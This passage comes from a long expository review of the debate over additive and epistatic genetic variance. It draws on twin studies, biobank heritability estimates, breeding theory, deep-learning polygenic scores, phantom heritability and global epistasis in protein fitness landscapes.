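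The interactions in these two examples all act in the same direction. *Beneath the surface of the sum* reports simulations in which variants affect a trait only through pairwise interactions of random size and direction. A sum of single effects still accounts for more than 80 per cent of the genetic variance when the variants come from the full range of frequencies, but less than half when all the interacting alleles have frequencies below 20 per cent.

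Crosses between inbred lines can test the frequency explanation. Every locus at which the two lines differ starts with allele frequencies of one half, so these crosses should show more non-additive variance than ordinary populations do. In the maize studies that Hill and colleagues reviewed, additive variance averaged 50 per cent of the sum of additive and dominance variance in these crosses and 57 per cent in open-pollinated populations. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it concerns dominance. They concluded that the evidence on epistasis could neither confirm nor reject their hypothesis.

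Apples fit the prediction better. *Genome-Enabled Estimates of Additive and Nonadditive Genetic Variances* examined families from controlled crosses, in which many loci are likely to be heterozygous, and estimated non-additive variance at 35 per cent and additive at 30 per cent. The paper suggests that high heterozygosity may have contributed to this result. Mainly additive variance is therefore to be expected in large, randomly mating populations, but less so in the offspring of a planned cross.

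### What twins show

Comparisons of twins avoid the need to know allele frequencies. Identical twins share every genetic effect, including all interactions. Fraternal twins share half the additive variance on average, but only a quarter of the variance from interactions between additive effects at two unlinked loci, because they must share alleles at both. They also share a quarter of the dominance variance. Let A, D and I be these three variances as fractions of the trait variance, and let C be the fraction due to the environment that twins have in common. If C is the same for both kinds of twins, and higher-order interactions are negligible, their correlations are

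r_identical = A + D + I + C

r_fraternal = A/2 + D/4 + I/4 + C

and so

r_identical − 2r_fraternal = (D + I)/2 − C

If genetic variance is purely additive and a shared environment has no effect, the correlation between identical twins is exactly twice the correlation between fraternal twins. Non-additive variance raises this ratio above two, and a shared environment lowers it below two.

Hill and colleagues collected published twin correlations for 86 traits from one Australian laboratory, using only studies with more than 100 pairs each of identical and fraternal twins. The correlations averaged 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, a ratio of two. For the 42 traits that came from clinical measurements, such as height and blood pressure, the averages were 0.67 and 0.35.

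The first pair of figures fits both the simplest reading, in which A is 0.58 and everything else is zero, and one in which A is 0.28, I is 0.20 and C is 0.10. Hill and colleagues think it unlikely that the other influences would cancel so exactly by chance. That is reasonable, though an average over 86 traits can hide traits that depart from the ratio in opposite directions. The equations also assume that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins, and that people do not choose partners who resemble them. If people do choose similar partners, fraternal twins are genetically more alike, which can conceal non-additive variance.

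Twin data on school performance can fit very different mixtures of genetic effects. *Beneath the surface of the sum* discusses a 2025 study that found correlations of 0.86 for identical twins and 0.49 for fraternal twins. The usual twin model attributes 74 per cent of the variance to additive effects and 12 per cent to the shared environment, but a mixture of 20 per cent additive, 35 per cent epistatic and 30 per cent shared environment fits almost equally well. *Assumptions and Properties of Limiting Pathway Models for Analysis of Epistasis* accepts that twin and family studies often lack the power to separate these components, but concludes from theory and other data that additive variance is probably much more important than epistatic variance.

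Researchers can now compare heritability estimates from twin studies with additive estimates from whole genomes. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* reports that twin studies put the heritability of height at about 0.8 and genomic methods recover about 0.7, which leaves little for non-additive effects to explain. For body mass index, the figures are about 0.7 and 0.3. The paper suggests that non-additive effects may account for much of this gap. The gap could also arise if identical twins have more similar environments than fraternal twins do, which would inflate the twin estimate.

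### Estimates from unrelated people

People who are not close relatives seldom share a household, so comparing them largely avoids the problem of family environment. Hivert, Sidorenko and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of non-additive genetic variance in human complex traits*, analysed 70 traits in 254,679 unrelated participants in the UK Biobank, a large British collection of genetic and health data. They used 1.1 million common variants to calculate how genetically similar each pair of people was, then estimated how strongly this similarity was associated with similarity in each trait. For interactions between additive effects, the relevant measure is essentially the square of this genetic similarity.

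In the published version of 2021, additive effects accounted for an average of 0.208 of the trait variance, dominance for 0.001 and additive-by-additive interaction for 0.055. The first two estimates are precise, but the interaction estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The earlier version put it at 0.058, with a standard error of 0.032 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.005 to 0.122. If the 0.055 estimate were exactly right, interaction would make up about a fifth of the genetic variance. The study therefore supports an upper limit on interaction variance of a little over half the additive variance on average, but it does not show that interaction variance is negligible.

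The imprecision comes from squaring genetic similarity. The similarity of two unrelated people typically differs from the average by only about 0.0045, and the square of that is about 0.00002. With so little variation, estimates for single traits were very unstable. The estimate for bone mineral density was −0.58, although a true variance cannot be negative. Hivert and colleagues calculated that even two million people would give only about a 76 per cent chance of detecting an interaction variance of 0.05.

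Interaction variance is also easier to miss when the study has not measured the causal variants. If a measured variant has a squared correlation of 0.8 with the causal one, it captures 80 per cent of the additive variance but only 64 per cent of the interaction variance. Direct searches have found some non-additive effects, such as the 11 gene–trait associations in *Deviations from genetic additivity driven by rare variants at biobank scale*. Even a precise estimate of zero interaction variance would not establish how the genes act, as Hivert and colleagues acknowledge and Huang and Mackay have argued at length.

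### Why breeders select on sums

A breeder wants to know which animals will have the best descendants. Parents pass on a favourable combination of alleles at unlinked loci only some of the time, because each generation reshuffles the genome. Mäki-Tanila and Hill express this through the regression of descendants on their ancestors. Ignoring higher-order terms, the slope for offspring on the average of their parents is (V_A + V_AA/2)/V_P, where V_A is the additive variance, V_AA is the variance from additive-by-additive interaction, and V_P is the phenotypic variance. For grandchildren on the average of their grandparents, the slope is (V_A + V_AA/4)/V_P. Half of the first generation's gain from interactions is therefore lost by the second, while the gain from V_A remains.

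This gives breeders a reason to use sums of gene effects even where they could measure interactions perfectly. A flexible computer model might identify the animals with the best offspring but still predict the best grandoffspring poorly. Mäki-Tanila and Hill see one narrow exception, for loci very close together on a chromosome. These usually pass to the offspring as a block, so a breeder could select a favourable combination and keep it.

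Artificial selection experiments support the use of additive accounts. Researchers began selecting maize for oil and protein content in the late nineteenth century. Crow reported that after more than 100 generations, the lines selected for high and low oil differed by about 32 times the original standard deviation, and selection for high oil was still raising oil content. Hill and colleagues add that a genetic analysis of a cross between such lines found many additive loci and almost no epistasis. However, similar crosses in poultry and mice showed strong interactions affecting body weight, and Hill and colleagues do not claim to understand why the results differ.

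Breeders can make steady progress even if an allele's effect changes over 100 generations, because they select among living animals or plants and only the average effects in the current population matter. Theorists often describe such selection with the infinitesimal model, in which so many loci affect a trait that selection hardly changes the genetic variance. Barton's *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?* shows that this model applies even when genes interact, provided that selection on each locus is weak compared with random changes in allele frequency.

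### Polygenic scores and their rivals

A polygenic score applies the same idea to people. Researchers first estimate an effect for each variant, usually by regressing the trait on the number of copies a person carries. They then add up the effects of the variants in a new person's genome. *Open problems in human trait genetics* gives the underlying model as

y = β1g1 + … + βkgk + ε

where g is the number of copies of each variant, β is its weight and ε covers everything else, including interactions. The weights are average effects, so they already include whatever part of the interactions a sum can capture. The new person usually comes from a population with a similar mix of genetic backgrounds, which is why the averages carry over. There is also a practical advantage in leaving out the rest. A million variants need a million weights, but they form about 500 billion pairs, and no existing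 study has enough people to estimate that many interactions accurately.

Neural networks can model interactions without a separate term for each pair. Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, tested them on 28 traits with data from up to 125,000 UK Biobank participants. They trained each network with and without the nonlinear functions between its layers. Without those functions, a network reduces to a weighted sum. Including them raised r², the squared correlation between predicted and actual values, by a median of 6.86 per cent, but the nonlinear networks still achieved only 93.2 per cent of the r² of an ordinary polygenic score. With environmental variables added, the networks reached 94.88 per cent of the performance of a linear model with the same kinds of information.

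Simulations by Kelemen and colleagues show that these comparisons reveal little about gene action. When traits were built entirely from interactions among four variants at a time, the nonlinear networks outperformed the linear ones by only about 10 per cent. When traits were purely additive, the nonlinear networks still had an advantage of 3.7 per cent, probably because they used correlations between neighbouring variants, which tend to be inherited together, to estimate additive effects better. A small nonlinear gain could therefore reflect extensive epistasis or none at all. The researchers reduced false signs of epistasis in the real data by supplying the networks with weights from existing scores. Their sample was also limited, since 21 of the 28 traits were cancers and all the participants had European ancestry.

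Results were similar for psychiatric disorders. *Deep learning-based polygenic scores enhance generalizability of psychiatric disorders prediction* combined several genetic scores with family history and found no significant advantage for deep learning over logistic regression, although there were tentative signs that deep learning generalised better. The paper suggests that the lack of a clear difference could mean either that interactions contribute little or that they are so numerous and slight that a linear model approximates them well.

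Which explanation is right hardly matters for prediction within one population, but it matters more when researchers apply the weights to another population. Hill and colleagues warned that if epistatic effects are real, a significant effect in one population may not appear in another with different allele frequencies.

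## The case that additive accounts hide the interactions

When an effect found in one population fails to appear in another, critics of additive accounts attribute the failure to interactions that average effects leave out. In *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics*, Mackay and Moore (2014) imagine a disease whose risk is high only in people with two copies of allele A2 at one locus and two copies of B2 at another. If everyone with this genotype falls ill and nobody else does, mating is random, and both alleles have frequency q, then a fraction q⁴ of the population has the disease and the average effect of each allele is q³.

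| Frequency of A2 and B2 | People with the disease | Average effect of each allele | Additive share of genetic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.25% | 0.125 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.729 | 85% |

A study of the population where the alleles are common would find both loci easily. A second study, where the alleles are rare, would probably find neither, and geneticists might dismiss the first result as a false positive even though the genes act identically in both populations. Mackay and Moore are wrong that most of the genetic variance would be additive when the alleles are rare (the table shows the opposite), but their main point holds. A patient with the dangerous genotype needs to know about the combination, and the average effect of each allele in the population is of little use.

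Mackay and Moore describe additivity in such cases as "an emergent property of underlying epistatic interaction networks". The view has roots in Sewall Wright's belief that alleles are often confined to a few genetic backgrounds. He pictured evolution as movement across a landscape with several peaks, each a combination of alleles that work well together. An allele that helps on one peak may do harm on another, so no single number describes its effect.

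### Whichever term goes first takes most of the variance

The usual regression fits the additive term first, and Huang and Mackay tried starting with a different one.

A locus has purely additive effects if, for example, aa has the value −1, Aa 0 and AA +1. When both alleles are equally common, the genetic variance is 0.5, and the usual regression assigns all of it to V_A. Huang and Mackay's alternative first groups Aa with AA, as if A were dominant. The aa individuals average −1 and the rest average ⅓, so the grouping accounts for ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅑ = ⅓, which is two thirds of the total variance. If variance is named after the term fitted first, this portion is "dominance variance", although the locus has no dominance.

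| How the locus really acts | Share taken by the additive term if it goes first | Share taken by the dominance term if it goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 100% | 67% |
| Completely dominant | 67% | 100% |

Both figures are 67 per cent because each is the squared correlation between the same two terms. When one term describes the trait perfectly, that squared correlation is the share of the trait's variance that the other can capture.

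An interaction term that is fitted first can likewise absorb variance that comes from additive effects. When two loci have equal and purely additive effects, it takes the same shares that V_A took in the additive × additive model, from 88 per cent of the variance when both alleles have a frequency of 0.1 down to zero at 0.5. Anyone who inferred gene action from the 88 per cent figure would conclude that additive effects hardly matter, even though the loci do not interact at all.

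Huang and Mackay extended the test to traits with 1,000 loci in simulated populations of 5,000. Whichever way the genes acted, each of the three terms almost always captured more than 40 per cent of the genetic variance when fitted alone. They then analysed the heights of 5,497 unrelated people of European ancestry, first treating the rarer allele of every variant as recessive, then pairing variants at random and fitting only interactions. Both arbitrary models were estimated to explain a substantial part of the variance in height, and more than the additive model did. The sample is small for this method, so the ranking may be due to chance, but the results show that a good fit is weak evidence of how the genes act.

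Huang and Mackay acknowledge that the three terms are not equally useful. The additive term did best in the simulations when it did not match the true gene action, probably because it requires no knowledge of which allele is dominant or which loci interact. They would keep V_A for predicting family resemblance and the response to selection, and they say that their own alternatives are useful only as counterexamples. Their argument also implies that a large V_A is not evidence for or against interaction. In their view, researchers can determine whether genes interact only by locating the genes and measuring what the different genotypes do.

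### Effects that change as a population evolves

Even within one population, an allele's average effect may change over time. Hansen (2013) argues in *Why Epistasis Is Important for Selection and Adaptation* that when selection makes one allele more common, it changes the genetic background of all the others, and so may change their effects.

In the interacting plant, each B allele adds 3 cm for every A allele present, so each allele's average effect can change substantially with the other's frequency. If the two alleles have frequencies p_A and p_B, the average effect of A is 5 + 6p_B and that of B is 6p_A. When both frequencies are 0.1, the effects are 5.6 cm and 0.6 cm, and additive variance makes up 95 per cent of the genetic variance. If a breeder then selects for height until every plant is AABB, the average plant gains 1.8 copies of each allele. The original effects predict an increase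 of 1.8 × (5.6 + 0.6) = 11.2 cm, but the true increase is 20.9 cm. If the two frequencies rise together, the additive share stays above 90 per cent, so the breeder cannot tell from it that the prediction is too low.

In this example, alleles that raise the trait strengthen one another. Hansen calls this positive directional epistasis, and it accelerates the response to selection. Under negative directional epistasis, these alleles weaken one another and the response slows. If interactions have no consistent direction, their effects on the response roughly cancel, and the population evolves much as it would if gene effects were additive. Under sign epistasis, whether an allele spreads or disappears may depend on which allele has already taken over at another locus.

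Hansen and two colleagues had worked out the mathematics in 2005 using the multilinear model. Let β be the strength of selection and ε̄ the average directional epistasis. Then, to a first approximation,

change in the mean per generation = βV_A + ½ε̄(βV_A)²

change in V_A per generation due to epistasis = 2βε̄V_A²

When selection is weak, βV_A is small and its square is much smaller, so epistasis hardly changes the mean within a generation. But its effect on V_A carries over into every later generation. This effect cannot be predicted from the interaction variance, which in the same model is approximately ½ε²V_A², where ε² is an average of squared interactions, because squaring removes their direction. The same interaction variance could therefore occur with a response to selection that accelerates, slows or matches the additive prediction.

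Hansen gives the same answer to the claim that gains from interaction fade as reproduction breaks up favourable combinations. He accepts the calculation, which dates to Bruce Griffing's work in 1960, but points out that Griffing held V_A constant and so excluded the lasting effect. He responds similarly to Crow's comparison with a Taylor series, since selection over many generations can take a population far from where it began.

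It is less clear how often this happens. The best example in Hansen's paper comes from chickens that researchers selected for high or low body size over 42 generations. An apparent single locus of large effect turned out to be four interacting loci, which had produced a considerably larger response than additive effects would have. In mice selected for size, however, the interactions were negative. Hansen grants that epistasis may often be unimportant for selection, either because there is little of it or because it has no consistent direction. The steady progress of the maize lines fits either explanation.

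Selection may also affect which kind of variance survives. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability*, Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013) simulated 51 patterns of interaction between two loci that affect fitness. Many patterns preserved genetic variation for a long time, but selection pushed allele frequencies towards values at which little of that variation was additive. They say this disagrees with Hill and colleagues, whose main calculations did not include selection. The result applies most directly to traits closely tied to survival and reproduction, and a model with only two loci may not represent traits with thousands.

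### Interactions in a wild monkeyflower

Most of these arguments rest on models, but Monnahan and Kelly (2015), in *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, measured interactions between loci that vary within a single wild population of the yellow monkeyflower, *Mimulus guttatus*, in Oregon. They chose seven loci that affect flower size and bred plants that differed at two of them at a time but were otherwise almost genetically identical. They grew all nine genotypes for 11 of the 21 possible pairs and analysed about 10,500 measurements.

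They then calculated V_A twice for each trait, once with the interactions and once using only the effects of changing one locus at a time in the standard inbred line. Because they did not know the allele frequencies in the wild, they averaged over 200 random sets of frequencies. The table gives results when all frequencies are equally likely.

| Trait | V_A from single-locus effects | V_A with interactions | Additive share of genetic variance, with interactions |
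|---|---|---|---|
| Days to first flower | 0.11 | 0.62 | 60% |
| Flower width | 0.29 | 0.23 | 64% |
| Distance between stigma and anther | 0.03 | 0.03 | 61% |
| Pistil length | 0.08 | 0.14 | 80% |

The results give both camps some support. As Hill and colleagues would expect, most of the variance was additive even though the interactions were typically about as large as the single-locus effects. But for two of the traits, V_A would be much smaller without the interactions. The average effects of some loci also depended heavily on allele frequencies at other loci, and in at least one case interactions reversed the sign of the effect.

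The evidence for interaction is weaker than the significance tests suggest. Adding 44 interaction terms significantly improved the fit for all four traits, but the Akaike information criterion, which penalises each extra term, favoured the model without interactions for every trait except the distance between stigma and anther. The flowering-time estimates are especially noisy, because without interactions the total genetic variance is estimated at 0.01, which is less than its additive part. Monnahan and Kelly also found no clear tendency towards positive or negative epistasis. On Hansen's theory, the overall response to selection would then look roughly additive, even if the effects of individual loci changed considerably.

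### Phantom heritability

In human genetics, the dispute became connected to the problem of missing heritability. By 2012, researchers had linked more than 1,200 loci to common diseases and traits, but for most traits these loci accounted for only a minority of the heritability estimated from family studies. Most geneticists assumed that undiscovered variants accounted for the rest. In *The mystery of missing heritability*, Zuk, Hechter and colleagues (2012) proposed that family studies may have overestimated heritability, which would make the missing portion smaller than it appeared.

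The usual twin estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. With the formulas for those correlations, this gives

2(r_identical − r_fraternal) = A + 1.5(D + I)

where A, D and I are again the additive, dominance and interaction shares of the trait variance. The shared environment cancels out, but non-additive variance counts one and a half times, and interactions among many loci count almost twice. If a trait involves interactions, the estimate will exceed A even when researchers have found every relevant variant. Zuk and colleagues call the excess, as a fraction of the estimate, phantom heritability.

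The limiting-pathway model illustrates how genetic variants can interact. A body may need several inputs to make something, such as the components of a molecular complex, and the scarcest input then sets the rate of production. In the model, each input is a sum of genetic and environmental effects, and the trait equals the lowest input. A variant that increases one input doesn't change the trait while another input is the scarcest, so variants in different pathways interact.

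The main example has four inputs, each with a heritability of 50 per cent, and siblings share half of the environmental variation in each. The twin correlations are 0.624 and 0.354, which gives an apparent heritability of 54.0 per cent, but the true additive figure is 25.4 per cent. A study that found every variant would therefore seem to explain only 47 per cent of the heritability, and researchers would keep looking for the other 53 per cent without finding it.

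Zuk and colleagues applied the model to Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease. If its genetics are additive, the 71 loci known at the time explained 21.5 per cent of the heritability. If the disease instead depends on three limiting pathways, they explained 57.5 per cent, and interactions accounted for 80 per cent of the missing heritability. The data could not distinguish these possibilities. A direct search for interactions would not easily settle the question, because in a similar model a study would need about 4,900 people to detect a variant that raises risk by 30 per cent, but about 450,000 to detect the interaction between two such variants. Zuk and colleagues claimed only that additivity was an untested assumption, not that real traits follow their model.

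### The reply from twins and genome sequences

William Hill and Naomi Wray were among those who replied, in *Assumptions and Properties of Limiting Pathway Models for Analysis of Epistasis*. The paper shows that for highly heritable traits, a large phantom share requires a large effect of the shared environment. A trait with twin correlations of 0.8 and 0.4, for example, has an apparent heritability of 0.8. If half of that is phantom, the equations require the shared environment to account for at least 13 per cent of the variance, and up to 20 per cent if the interactions involve many loci. The constraint is weaker for less heritable traits.

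The paper also questions the assumption that the pathways are independent and equally likely to be the limiting one. With two pathways, a difference of one standard deviation between their averages cuts phantom heritability roughly in half, because the trait then depends mostly on one of them. Genes that affect several pathways in the same direction also reduce phantom heritability, but negative correlations between pathways increase it.

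Genome sequences have since accounted for much of the missing heritability. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 40 million variants in 347,630 unrelated UK Biobank participants. Zuk and colleagues had accepted that comparing unrelated people avoids the inflation of heritability estimates caused by interactions. Averaged over 34 traits, the additive effects of the sequenced variants captured about 88 per cent of the heritability estimated from relatives in the same database, with 68 per cent from common variants and 20 per cent from rare ones. The figure varied widely between traits and was only 34 per cent for the length of telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes.

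This leaves much less room for phantom heritability than the 53 per cent in the four-pathway example, but the two figures are not directly comparable. For most traits, Wainschtein and colleagues included a separate term for non-additive effects when they analysed the relatives, so they had already tried to remove any phantom part before the comparison. The possible sources they list for the remaining 12 per cent include interactions, very rare variants and stretches of DNA that their methods missed.

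A blog post on these results, *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, puts typical twin estimates at 50 to 60 per cent and molecular estimates of additive heritability at about 30 per cent. Zuk and colleagues were therefore probably right that the family figures were too high. The post attributes the excess to the environments that relatives share. It compares two methods. One uses differences between siblings and so picks up interactions that siblings have in common, while the other largely excludes them. Both give averages of about 30 per cent, which suggests that interactions add little, though the two studies mostly covered different traits. Body mass index may be an exception, with estimates of 39 to 55 per cent from siblings and 29 to 34 per cent from methods that exclude most interactions.

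In yeast, researchers can measure the total genetic contribution directly by growing many copies of each genotype, and the additive part is sometimes much smaller than the total. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* reports that genes accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variance in ten traits, but additive effects accounted for 38 to 76 per cent. In an earlier cross, *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation* found that additive effects accounted for 43 per cent of the variance on average, and interactions between pairs of loci for 9 per cent.

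### What an explanation should report

Both camps accept that genes interact and that additive variance is usually the largest genetic component in outbred populations. They disagree about what an explanation of a trait should contain. Crow and Hill want to explain differences within a population, such as why some cows give more milk than others and how much more their daughters will give. Average effects, which include any contributions from interactions, are enough to explain those differences. Hansen, Mackay and Moore think an explanation should describe how genotypes produce traits, so that it still applies when allele frequencies change or when the question concerns one patient.

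A gene can be important to how the body produces a trait but explain little of how that trait varies between people. Zuk and colleagues mention the gene for HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme that helps make cholesterol. Its variants explain only a tiny fraction of the differences in cholesterol between people, yet drugs that target the enzyme can lower cholesterol substantially. Ranking genes by their average effects correctly places this one low as a cause of those differences, but anyone who used the ranking to choose a drug target would probably overlook it.

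## The case that one nonlinear scale explains most interactions

Defenders and critics of average effects usually ask how well effects add on the measured trait. A third position is that most mutations have fixed effects, but on a quantity that nobody measures directly, such as protein stability. A single curve converts this hidden quantity into the measured trait. Because the curve bends, the same mutation appears to have different effects in different genetic backgrounds.

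For n mutations, the model is

φ = φ0 + θ1x1 + … + θnxn

y = g(φ)

where x is 1 if a mutation is present and 0 if it is absent, θ is the mutation's fixed effect on the hidden quantity φ, g is the curve and y is the measured trait. Geneticists call the resulting interactions global epistasis, because one curve affects every mutation. They contrast it with specific or idiosyncratic epistasis, which involves particular combinations of mutations and remains even on the hidden scale. The model needs one number for each mutation, a starting value and a few more numbers for the shape of the curve.

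### Choosing the scale

The idea goes back to Fisher. According to *Distinguishing direct interactions from global epistasis using rank statistics* (Carlson, Andrews and Simons, 2025), Fisher used the term "metrical bias" for apparent interactions that come from the choice of scale, and supposed that a suitable transformation could often remove them.

In an earlier example, one mutation doubled a trait and another tripled it. Suppose the trait is a microbe's growth and a third mutation multiplies it by 5 in any genetic background.

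| Mutations present | Growth | Logarithm of growth (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0.30 |
| B | 3 | 0.48 |
| C | 5 | 0.70 |
| A and B | 6 | 0.78 |
| A and C | 10 | 1.00 |
| B and C | 15 | 1.18 |
| A, B and C | 30 | 1.48 |

On the original scale, the single effects are 1, 2 and 4, the pairwise interactions are 2, 4 and 8, and the three-way interaction is 8. An investigator using only these figures would report strong high-order epistasis. On the logarithmic scale, every entry is the sum of the single effects, apart from rounding, and all four interactions are zero.

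No increasing transformation can remove sign epistasis. In the earlier invented example, the first change raised a trait from 10 to 12 in one background and lowered it from 14 to 13 in another. An increasing function keeps 12 above 10 and 13 below 14, so the first change would need a hidden effect that was both positive and negative. A curve that peaks at an intermediate value of φ could fit these numbers. Masking, where a change has no effect in one background, requires a curve with a flat stretch.

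A single nonlinear scale fits four genotypes too easily. If each of two mutations raises the trait with or without the other, some increasing curve will always make their effects additive. For example, trait values of 10, 12, 14 and 19 become additive when replaced with hidden values of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The one-scale explanation is testable only when many mutations have to share the same curve.

If all mutations act through the same increasing curve, their rank order must be the same in every background, so a mutation that changes rank reveals a specific interaction. Carlson and colleagues look for these changes by comparing each mutation's rank on its own with its rank alongside a second mutation, then simulating measurement noise to see how large a shift could arise by chance. Their method doesn't require estimating the curve. In three large protein experiments, it identified amino acids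 that touch each other about as accurately as more complicated methods did. But it misses interactions too weak to change the order, and the ranks are mostly noise where the curve is nearly flat.

### Diminishing returns

Some of the best-known evidence that fitness gains shrink as fitness rises comes from evolving microbes. *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* (Reddy and Desai, 2021) describes twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that evolved separately in the same laboratory conditions. They acquired different mutations, but their fitness rose along remarkably similar paths, quickly at first and then more slowly. In another experiment, with 640 yeast populations descended from 64 founders, the populations with less fit founders adapted faster. Individual beneficial mutations also helped less when researchers put them into fitter strains, a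 pattern called diminishing returns.

A curve that flattens as it rises would explain this. One example in *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* is F = 1 − exp(−φ), where F is fitness. A mutation that adds s to φ then changes fitness by

ΔF = (1 − F)(1 − e^(−s))

so its benefit falls in a straight line as the fitness of the background rises. If s is 0.69, the mutation always halves the distance to the maximum of 1. It adds 0.5 to a strain with a fitness of 0, 0.25 to a strain at 0.5 and only 0.05 to a strain at 0.9.

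Harmful mutations are harder for this explanation to account for. A mutation that subtracts 0.69 from φ doubles the distance to the maximum, so it lowers fitness by 0.5 in the strain at 0.5 but by only 0.1 in the strain at 0.9. On the same curve, harmful mutations should therefore do less damage in fitter strains. Reddy and Desai point to yeast experiments in which many harmful mutations instead did more damage in fitter strains. A curve that steepens as it rises would produce this pattern, but it would also make beneficial mutations more helpful in fitter strains, and a single increasing curve cannot both steepen and flatten over the same range of fitness.

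Some mutations follow neither trend. The review *Epistasis and evolution* concludes that such patterns are common but depend on the environment, the level of biological organisation and how genetically different the strains are.

### Fitting a curve to proteins

Protein physics gives a reason to expect a nonlinear scale. If a protein can switch between a working and a non-working state, the effects of mutations on the energy difference between the two states may add up, while an experiment measures the fraction of molecules that work. That fraction must stay between zero and one, so it follows an S-shaped curve as the energy difference changes.

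Otwinowski, McCandlish and Plotkin estimated the curve from data without choosing its form in advance in *Inferring the shape of global epistasis* (2018). They built it from I-splines, simple functions that rise and never fall. A sum of I-splines with non-negative weights also never falls, but it can steepen or flatten in different places. They fitted the weights and the hidden effects of the mutations together to make the observed measurements as probable as possible. All three proteins they studied showed strong nonlinearity. The curve accounted for nearly all the measured variation in some, while others also had substantial specific interactions.

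The broadest support comes from Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, who reanalysed 20 datasets on antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and other molecules. Each dataset covered between 32 and 160,000 possible genotypes, with at least 40 per cent of them measured. They used a curve with only two adjustable numbers, the lower bound L and the upper bound U of the measured trait:

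y = L + (U − L)/(1 + e^(−φ))

They then tested how well the model predicted genotypes left out of the fitting. R² is the share of the variance in those genotypes that the model accounts for.

| Terms in the model | Median R² without the curve | Median R² with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Single effects and pairs | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Single effects, pairs and triples | 0.95 | 0.98 |

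The curve's two parameters improved the median fit more than all the pairwise terms did. With both the curve and the pairwise terms, R² was at least 0.92 in every dataset. In every dataset, predictions were off by more than a fifth of the trait's range for at most 2 per cent of genotypes.

A single curve did not explain every interaction. In a green fluorescent protein, pairwise terms still accounted for 38 per cent of the variance, and many of them linked five sites around the part that emits light. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments held most of each protein constant, and so probably preserved its overall shape. A set of variants that folded in several ways might show more high-order epistasis.

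More recent work on proteins has found both simple rules and specific interactions. *One billion year old rules of protein stability revealed* (2025) describes experiments on SH3 domains, a family of protein modules. Its first author, Albert Escobedo, described the rules of their stability as "more like Lego than Jenga", because a single change seldom threatens the whole structure. On the hidden-scale view, effects should add on a quantity like stability. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* (2025) analysed an antibody with two statistical methods, and both found specific interactions among up to three sites but only noise at higher orders.

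### What the protein fits measure

*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (Dupic, Phillips and Desai, 2024) is a reply to an early version of Park and colleagues' paper. Dupic and colleagues' group had produced several of the 20 datasets and reported important high-order interactions in them.

Part of the dispute concerns the reference genotype. Park and colleagues average each effect over all backgrounds, and argue that measuring from a wild type makes proteins look more complicated than they are. When they calculated effects by subtraction from the wild type and used those effects to predict genotypes with more mutations, the median R² was below 0.2. Dupic and colleagues reply that most of the original studies instead fitted the reference-based terms by regression, which averages out much of the noise. With two possible amino acids per site, such a regression makes the same predictions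 as the averaged model, and a simple formula converts one set of coefficients into the other.

Both groups illustrate the point with four genotypes like those of the digestion bacteria. The single effects are zero when measured from the genotype with neither allele, but an additive regression still accounts for 67 per cent of the variance. In their response, *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) accept that the predictions agree but object that the regression assigns to the single effects variance that belongs to the interaction under the reference-based definition.

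Both descriptions fit the same measurements equally well, so the choice between them cannot show how much amino acids interact. The choice depends on the question being asked. Dupic and colleagues prefer reference-based terms for tracing how an antibody evolved from its ancestor, because each mutation arose in one particular background. They consider averages better suited to populations in which sexual reproduction keeps reshuffling the backgrounds.

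Their stronger objection is that "variance explained" is a poor measure of how much interactions matter. They simulated a protein with 12 variable sites in which the three-way terms had the same total size as the pairwise terms and the single effects. Adding the three-way terms to the model barely increased the variance explained. This is because, when all alleles have a frequency of one half, each extra locus in an interaction multiplies its variance by p(1 − p), or ¼. A single effect of 1 contributes ¼ to the variance, a pairwise interaction of 1 contributes 1/16 and a three-way interaction of 1 contributes 1/64. The three-way interaction may still determine whether the next mutation helps or harms, and so which evolutionary paths are open.

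Park and colleagues answer that large high-order terms with little effect on the variance are a sign of noise. A five-way term measured from a single reference combines 32 measurements, and their errors accumulate. In a simulation with no five-way interactions, a little noise made the estimated five-way terms larger than all the others.

This answer is less convincing for the antibody data that Dupic and colleagues discuss, where some five-way terms reach 0.5 with an estimated error of about 0.005. The antibody has 16 variable sites, so a regression that stops at five-way terms averages each of them over the 2,048 combinations of the other eleven sites. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the largest terms. A nonlinear scale still could, because it also produces consistent high-order interactions, as in the example of mutations that multiply growth.

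The more important disagreement is therefore about whether to fit a curve at all. Many of the datasets record binding strength as a free energy, a scale on which biochemists already expect effects to add. Dupic and colleagues argue that transforming such data further may hide real interactions. They simulated 12 sites with additive effects, four pairwise interactions and no curve. When they plotted the simulated values against the best additive prediction, the points still formed a curve, which an investigator could easily mistake for an effect of the instrument's limits. In their own antibody data, a logistic transformation changed the order of the best model by at most one. Several of the clusters at very high or low binding strength corresponded to particular mutations.

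Park and colleagues respond that instruments have limits even when their output is a free energy. They also tested their method on simulated data with specific interactions and no curve. The method placed the bounds so far outside the range of the data that the fitted curve was almost straight within it, and the interactions were left intact. The method therefore does not always absorb specific interactions, but this test does not rule out the case that Dupic and colleagues constructed.

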